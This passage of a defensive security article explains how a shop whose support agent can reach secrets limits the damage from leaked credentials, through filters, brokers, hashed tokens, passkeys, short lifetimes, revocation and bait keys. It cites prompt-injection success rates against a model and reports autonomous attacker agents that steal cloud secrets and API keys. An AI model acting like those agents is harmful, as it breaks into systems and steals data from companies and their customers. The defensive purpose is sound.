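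1 − (1 − 0.026 × 0.19)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

compared with about 73% without the filter. But the calculation is optimistic, because an attacker can ask for the secret in a form that the filter misses.

If a filter checks only the final reply, a secret can still leave in an email or a web address, and the model's provider has already received it. Joe-b-security's agent filters command output before it enters the conversation history, which covers all of these routes. Fernhill could similarly remove likely passwords from tickets when customers submit the form.

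Instructions and training help for the same reason filters do, and have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them. That rate is low for a model, but still too high for the model's resistance to be a signing key's only protection.

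### Tasks that seem to need the raw secret

Some programs have to work with the secret itself, which is a reasonable objection to brokers. For example, a program that calls Amazon's cloud service uses the secret key to compute a signature, then sends the signature instead of the key. Amazon checks the signature, so if the program has only a placeholder, the signature is wrong and the request fails. Other programs check the format of a key when they start and may reject the placeholder.

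OpenAI's approach is to keep the secret in the developer's application and give the agent a function that carries out the operation. The agent might call this function to list the files in a storage folder. The application then signs the request, sends it and returns the list.

A function that signs with a key the model can't see has to limit what it signs. If it signs any text the model supplies, an attacker can have the agent sign a login for an administrator. As long as he can reach the agent, this is as useful to him as having the key. A function that uses a session-signing key should sign only for the user who is logged in, and a support agent does not need one.

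People also ask agents to find out why a login fails, and agents can often do this without seeing the credential. In the Corvic test, FRED returned a missing-key error because the broker had put the key in the wrong part of the request. A person or an agent could correct that without seeing the key.

Some old or unusual programs will still need the real credential. The developer can run these programs outside the agent's sandbox and return only the results to the agent. If that isn't possible, the agent should get a short-lived credential with few permissions, never the one the rest of the company uses.

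## Making a leaked credential worth little

Filters miss some secrets, and a few programs will always need a real key, so Fernhill's developers have to plan for an attacker who already has one of their credentials. The decisions they made before the leak largely determine what the attacker can do with that credential.

### Storing a hash instead of the token

Fernhill hashes passwords but stores each session token in the form in which the browser sends it. It could hash the tokens as well:

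1. At login, the server generates a random token, sends it to the browser and stores only the token's hash in the sessions table.
2. With each later request, the browser sends the token.
3. The server hashes what it received and looks for a row with that hash.

An attacker who gets the row has only the hash, which the server would hash again and reject, so he would have to guess the token itself. For a token of 32 hexadecimal characters, the average time on the machine with eight graphics cards that Specops tested would be

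3.4 × 10³⁸ / (2 × 221 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁶ seconds, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ years.

That figure is for SHA-256. Random tokens, unlike passwords, don't need a slow hash, which helps because the server has to compute the hash on every request. NIST's current digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), similarly accept an ordinary one-way function for long random codes on printed lists of one-time codes, but require a salt and a slow password hash for shorter ones.

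Hashing also works for reset links and for API keys that Fernhill issues to others. It doesn't protect a six-digit login code, because the same machine could try all million possibilities in about five microseconds. Fernhill also can't hash a key that it has to send to another company, such as the one for its notification service. And a hash in the database doesn't protect copies elsewhere, such as a reset link in a customer's mailbox.

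Storing hashes instead of session tokens is one of the easiest protections to add for a shop whose agent can query the sessions table. The developers can switch without logging anyone out by replacing each stored token with its hash when the new code goes live.

### Passkeys

A passkey is a pair of matching keys that replaces a password. The user's device keeps the private key, and the server stores the public key. When Dana logs in, the server sends a random number, her device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The public key can't make signatures, so if Dana's row in the users table leaks, the attacker can't log in with it and gets no password hash to crack.

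Browsers use a passkey only on the site the user created it for, so a fake login page can't collect it. NIST's guidelines have three levels of assurance, and at the middle level a service must offer at least one phishing-resistant way to log in. Passkeys that sync between devices are acceptable at that level but not at the highest, which requires a private key that can't be exported.

Passkeys protect against an attacker who can read the users table, but not against one who can change it, because they could add their own public key to Dana's row. If Fernhill still lets people log in with a password or a reset link, an attacker can use those instead.

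The server still issues a session token after a passkey login, and a thief can steal that token. In September, Microsoft (2026) described phishing sites that posed as passkey setup pages. In one case the attacker got through multi-factor authentication, possibly by relaying the victim's login through a fake page, and then used the same session to access other applications. A real passkey would have blocked a relayed login but wouldn't have protected a session token stolen afterwards.

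### Tokens that need a private key

A token stops being a bearer credential if the server ties it to a private key that stays with the client, the program that uses the token. One method is DPoP, which the internet standard RFC 9449 (2023) describes for OAuth, the system through which apps get tokens to act for a user.

1. The app creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the public key when it asks the login service for a token. The login service ties the token to a fingerprint of that key.
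3. With every later request, the app sends the token and a new proof.
4. The receiving service checks the proof's signature, checks that the proof matches this request and this token, and compares the public key with the fingerprint.

The proof has this form:

proof = public key + signature over (request type, web address, time, unique number, hash of the token)

Someone who finds the token in a log or an agent's transcript can't create the proof. A copied proof works only for the same type of request to the same address, and under the standard, services should accept it for only seconds or minutes. A service can also reject a proof if it has already seen the proof's unique number.

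An older standard, RFC 8705 (2020), ties the token to a certificate instead. The client proves it has the certificate's private key when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each request. This method suits two servers that communicate regularly, such as Fernhill's and a delivery company's. It is awkward for browser users, because somebody has to install a certificate on each device.

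Neither standard covers an ordinary session cookie like Fernhill's. Google has developed a similar method for browsers called Device Bound Session Credentials. The cookie lasts only a few minutes, and to get the next one, the browser has to prove that it has a private key.

None of these methods helps if the private key is in a file that the agent can read, because the agent could leak the key along with the token. The key should be in hardware or in a broker outside the agent's reach. Even then, malware on the client's machine can request signatures for as long as it runs.

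### Narrow permissions and a fresh login

A working credential's permissions limit the damage an attacker can do with it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who used two application accounts in a company's Azure cloud. In about seven minutes, the intruder made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, using an application account that had permission to delete them. Most of the targeted storage accounts were lost. Passkeys for employees would have made no difference, because an application logs in with its own credential.

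Some deletions failed because administrators had locked the resources or turned on deletion protection. Other attempts, against databases, failed only because the intruder used the wrong API version, a mistake defenders can't rely on.

A site can ask people to log in again before they make sensitive changes to their accounts. A thief with Dana's session token could then see her address and orders, but he couldn't change her email address, register his own phone or create an API key. He would lose access when the session ended. The standard RFC 9470 (2023) lets a service reject a request because the user's login is too old or too weak, and specify what kind of login it needs.

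The fresh login has to use something that didn't leak with the token. A passkey works well, while a postcode that the support agent can look up is useless.

### Signing keys in hardware

A hardware security module signs data with a key that nobody can copy out of the device. The server sends the module the user's identity and the expiry time and gets back a signature. Attias could forge n8n's cookie because the signing key was in a file he could read. If the key had been in a module, he would have had no key to sign with.

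An attacker who takes over the server can still use the module to sign tokens. He can't create any more once the owner has removed him, but the ones he has already created work until they expire, so the owner may have to replace the key anyway.

A company can reduce the risk without special hardware by signing tokens with a key pair. If all services share one secret with the login service, each can create tokens as well as check them, so a leak from any of them lets an attacker forge tokens. With a key pair, only the login service needs the private key. The other services check signatures with the public key, which is harmless if it leaks.

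### How quickly attackers use a secret

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which LLM agents plan and carry out attacks, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Anyone who has such a secret can log in to a company's cloud as one of its applications.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes one intrusion. An AI agent searched public code, found an application secret and logged in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. It then requested data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. The first requests used the wrong version of the interface and failed, but about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right version. It obtained the first data from the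 vault five minutes after starting its search.

GitGuardian writes that the agent needed no human help. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that Microsoft presents the failed and corrected requests as signs of adaptive problem-solving, and it stresses that five minutes was one observed case, not an average. The sources also differ on the tool. GitGuardian places the case in an ARTEX campaign, but according to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general.

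Some ARTEX intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to an FBI alert of 13 November quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. These were the fastest cases, according to International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. The alert also describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions without multi-factor authentication, which exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

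Both times start when the attacker begins searching, so they don't measure how long a leaked secret is exposed before somebody finds it. Bait experiments better measure what happens after the theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) put working bait keys for Amazon's cloud in fake .env files. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of the keys and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried to use the stolen key to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model.

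AWS recorded a similar speed on a decoy MCP server. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), an intruder tested the cloud credentials found there in less than ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. AWS has moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

Owners are much slower to cancel leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The sample leaves out any secret that an owner cancelled before GitGuardian's first check, so it overstates how long the average secret keeps working. Even so, an attacker who searches four-year-old code has a good chance of finding working keys.

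### What a shorter lifetime changes

Suppose a Fernhill session token works for a time L after login and leaks at a random moment during that time. If the thief needs a time T to finish what he wants to do, the chance that the token lasts long enough is

1 − T / L

or zero if T is longer than L. The table uses the times from the bait keys, the Microsoft case and the FBI alert as examples of T.

| Token lifetime | Thief needs 10 seconds | Thief needs 5 minutes | Thief needs 3 hours |
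|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 92% | 0% |
| 24 hours | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 87.5% |
| 2 weeks, Django's default | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |

A token that expires after an hour would therefore rarely stop an attack as fast as the one Microsoft described, but it would stop a slower intruder unless they used that hour to create another credential.

A short lifetime helps much more against old copies. If Fernhill has 1,000 logins a day and nobody logs out, the number of working tokens at any moment is

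logins per day × lifetime in days

which is 14,000 for a lifetime of two weeks and about 42 for one hour. Tokens in last month's debug logs or an agent's old transcripts would all be dead. The calculation assumes that customers don't log in more often when sessions are shorter, which some would.

An inactivity limit alone isn't enough, because a thief can keep a session active by sending a request every few minutes. NIST therefore also limits the total length of a session. At its middle security level, it recommends ending a session after one hour of inactivity or 24 hours after login, whichever comes first. At the highest level, the limits are 15 minutes and 12 hours.

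Long-lived refresh tokens can undo the benefit of short-lived access tokens. RFC 9700 (2025), the current security advice for OAuth, requires apps that can't keep a secret, such as phone apps, to tie the refresh token to a private key or replace it at every use. If a token that is replaced at every use is stolen, either the thief or the real app will soon present one that has already been used. The login service can then cancel the current token too.

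Programs that run in a cloud can often do without a stored secret. Microsoft recommends managed identities, in which the cloud platform recognises the program and gives it short-lived tokens. This removes the key from the code, but an attacker who can run commands as that program can request tokens as well. On 17 November, attackers published two versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package that tried to request such tokens. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder says that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". He advises companies to delete the build environment after each job and let its credentials expire within the hour.

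### Cancelling a leaked credential

When Fernhill learns that a credential has leaked, the steps should come in this order.

1. Revoke the credential. The developers cancel it at the service that accepts it. Removing it from the code isn't enough, and not only because of forks. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the developer had deleted in the very next change.
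2. End live sessions. A thief who logged in with a stolen password may stay logged in after the owner changes it. The server has to delete his session and cancel any refresh tokens. StepSecurity, which analysed the malicious agent-framework package, likewise warns that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued.
3. Replace the signing key if it was exposed. Companies normally accept the old and the new key together for a while, so that nobody has to log in again. After a leak they can't allow this overlap, because the thief could go on signing tokens with the old key. If the key has leaked, this step is as urgent as step 1, since he can replace every session that Fernhill ends with a forged one.
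4. Search the logs. The developers look for use of the credential from unfamiliar addresses, and for anything the thief added.

Step 4 often reveals the attacker's way back in. Microsoft (2026) reported in May that an intruder it calls Storm-2949 tried to add new credentials to an application's account. GitGuardian recommends checking for new keys, accounts and role assignments after every credential replacement.

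Skipping step 1 can harm even a large company. In May 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub secrets to publish malicious packages. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and that the same attackers seem to have used them again about a month later to compromise 73 of its repositories.

Logs may not show whether anyone read a secret. *Hunting the APIM Classic compromise with the logs you have* (TobyG, 2026) describes an intrusion into Azure API Management, Microsoft's service for running programming interfaces. It explains that most customers can't find out whether the attackers took their secrets, because the route the attackers most likely used leaves nothing in the customers' logs. Microsoft's incident responders say that thefts from a key vault are also much harder to investigate if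 the owner didn't set up detailed logging beforehand. When the logs can't show whether secrets were taken, the safe course is to treat every secret the attackers could have reached as stolen.

Fast attacks can be easy to see in logs. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports one ARTEX password-guessing campaign that produced more than 151,000 failed logins, at a peak of 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it expects that later ones may be quieter. But an attacker with a valid credential doesn't need to guess, so an alarm for failed logins won't go off, and the attacker's first login may look like the application's normal activity.

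### Bait credentials

A bait credential looks real but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Fernhill could put a made-up administrator in its users table and a session token for her in the sessions table. If a request arrives with that token, someone has read the table. The server rejects the request and alerts the developers, who can start revoking the real tokens. If Fernhill hashes its tokens, it has to put the bait somewhere that normally holds a readable secret, such as a .env file.

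This alarm would go off however the attacker got in, whether through prompt injection, a web flaw or a copied backup. With an agent, Fernhill can get an even earlier warning, because the program around the model can search each tool result for the bait and stop the conversation before the text reaches the model.

The bait keys in hrbrmstr's experiment raised an alert within seconds of the theft, when the thief tried to use them. Microsoft recommends bait credentials and decoy systems against ARTEX, and says that decoys reduced attack traffic and detected attackers precisely, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*.

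Amazon set up decoys that imitated popular services for accessing language models, and attackers' agents sent prompts to them. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the prompts contained the agents' working records. These showed that the agents had spent about a month stealing API keys from exposed AI applications, checking which ones worked and using them to pay for more searches.

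Bait doesn't detect a thief who never tries it, as in Moore's experiment, and an attacker may recognise it. For example, the identifier of an AWS key reveals which account the key belongs to, so an attacker can check it against accounts known to issue bait. Bait can also cause false alarms. In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, a bait password would have usefully flagged the agents that logged in as superuser, but the alert wouldn't have meant that anyone was attacking.

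### What these measures cost

| Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Hashed tokens | A small change to the code, and staff can no longer read a working token from the database when they look into a fault |
| Passkeys | A safe way back in for people who lose their devices |
| Tokens tied to a private key | Changes to both the client and the server, and a new login if the client loses its key |
| Short lifetimes | More frequent logins |
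| Fresh login before sensitive changes | An extra step, but only for a few actions |
| Signing keys in hardware | Fees, and no new logins while the module is unavailable |
| Bait credentials | Someone has to respond to the alarm at any hour |

Frequent logins are the drawback of short sessions that people notice most. A staff member whose sessions last two weeks logs in about 26 times a year. With a 24-hour limit, she logs in about 250 times, once each working day. That is tolerable with a passkey, which takes a few seconds, but irritating with a long password and a phone code. People who log in often may also be less likely to notice a fake login page. Fernhill could reasonably keep customers logged in for weeks and apply the 24-hour limit only to staff, since an attacker can do more damage with a staff account.

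Replacing a key can stop every program that uses it. If Fernhill cancels the key for its notification service without warning, customers won't hear about their parcels until someone has installed a new key in each program that needs it. GitGuardian therefore advises finding out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it. For a planned replacement, the developers can often create the new key first, switch the programs over and then cancel the old one. After a leak, keeping the old key working during the switch gives the thief more time to use it. An hour's delay may be acceptable if the key can only send three standard messages, but if it can read every row in the database, Fernhill should cancel it at once and accept the outage.

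Many secrets leaked in 2022 still work, probably partly because companies don't know what will break if they replace them. A company can reduce this uncertainty by keeping a list of where each credential is used and replacing credentials on a regular schedule, so that the first replacement doesn't happen in an emergency. NIST advises against scheduled changes for people's passwords, because users forced to change them tend to choose weaker ones. Its guidelines require a new password only when there is evidence that the old one has leaked.
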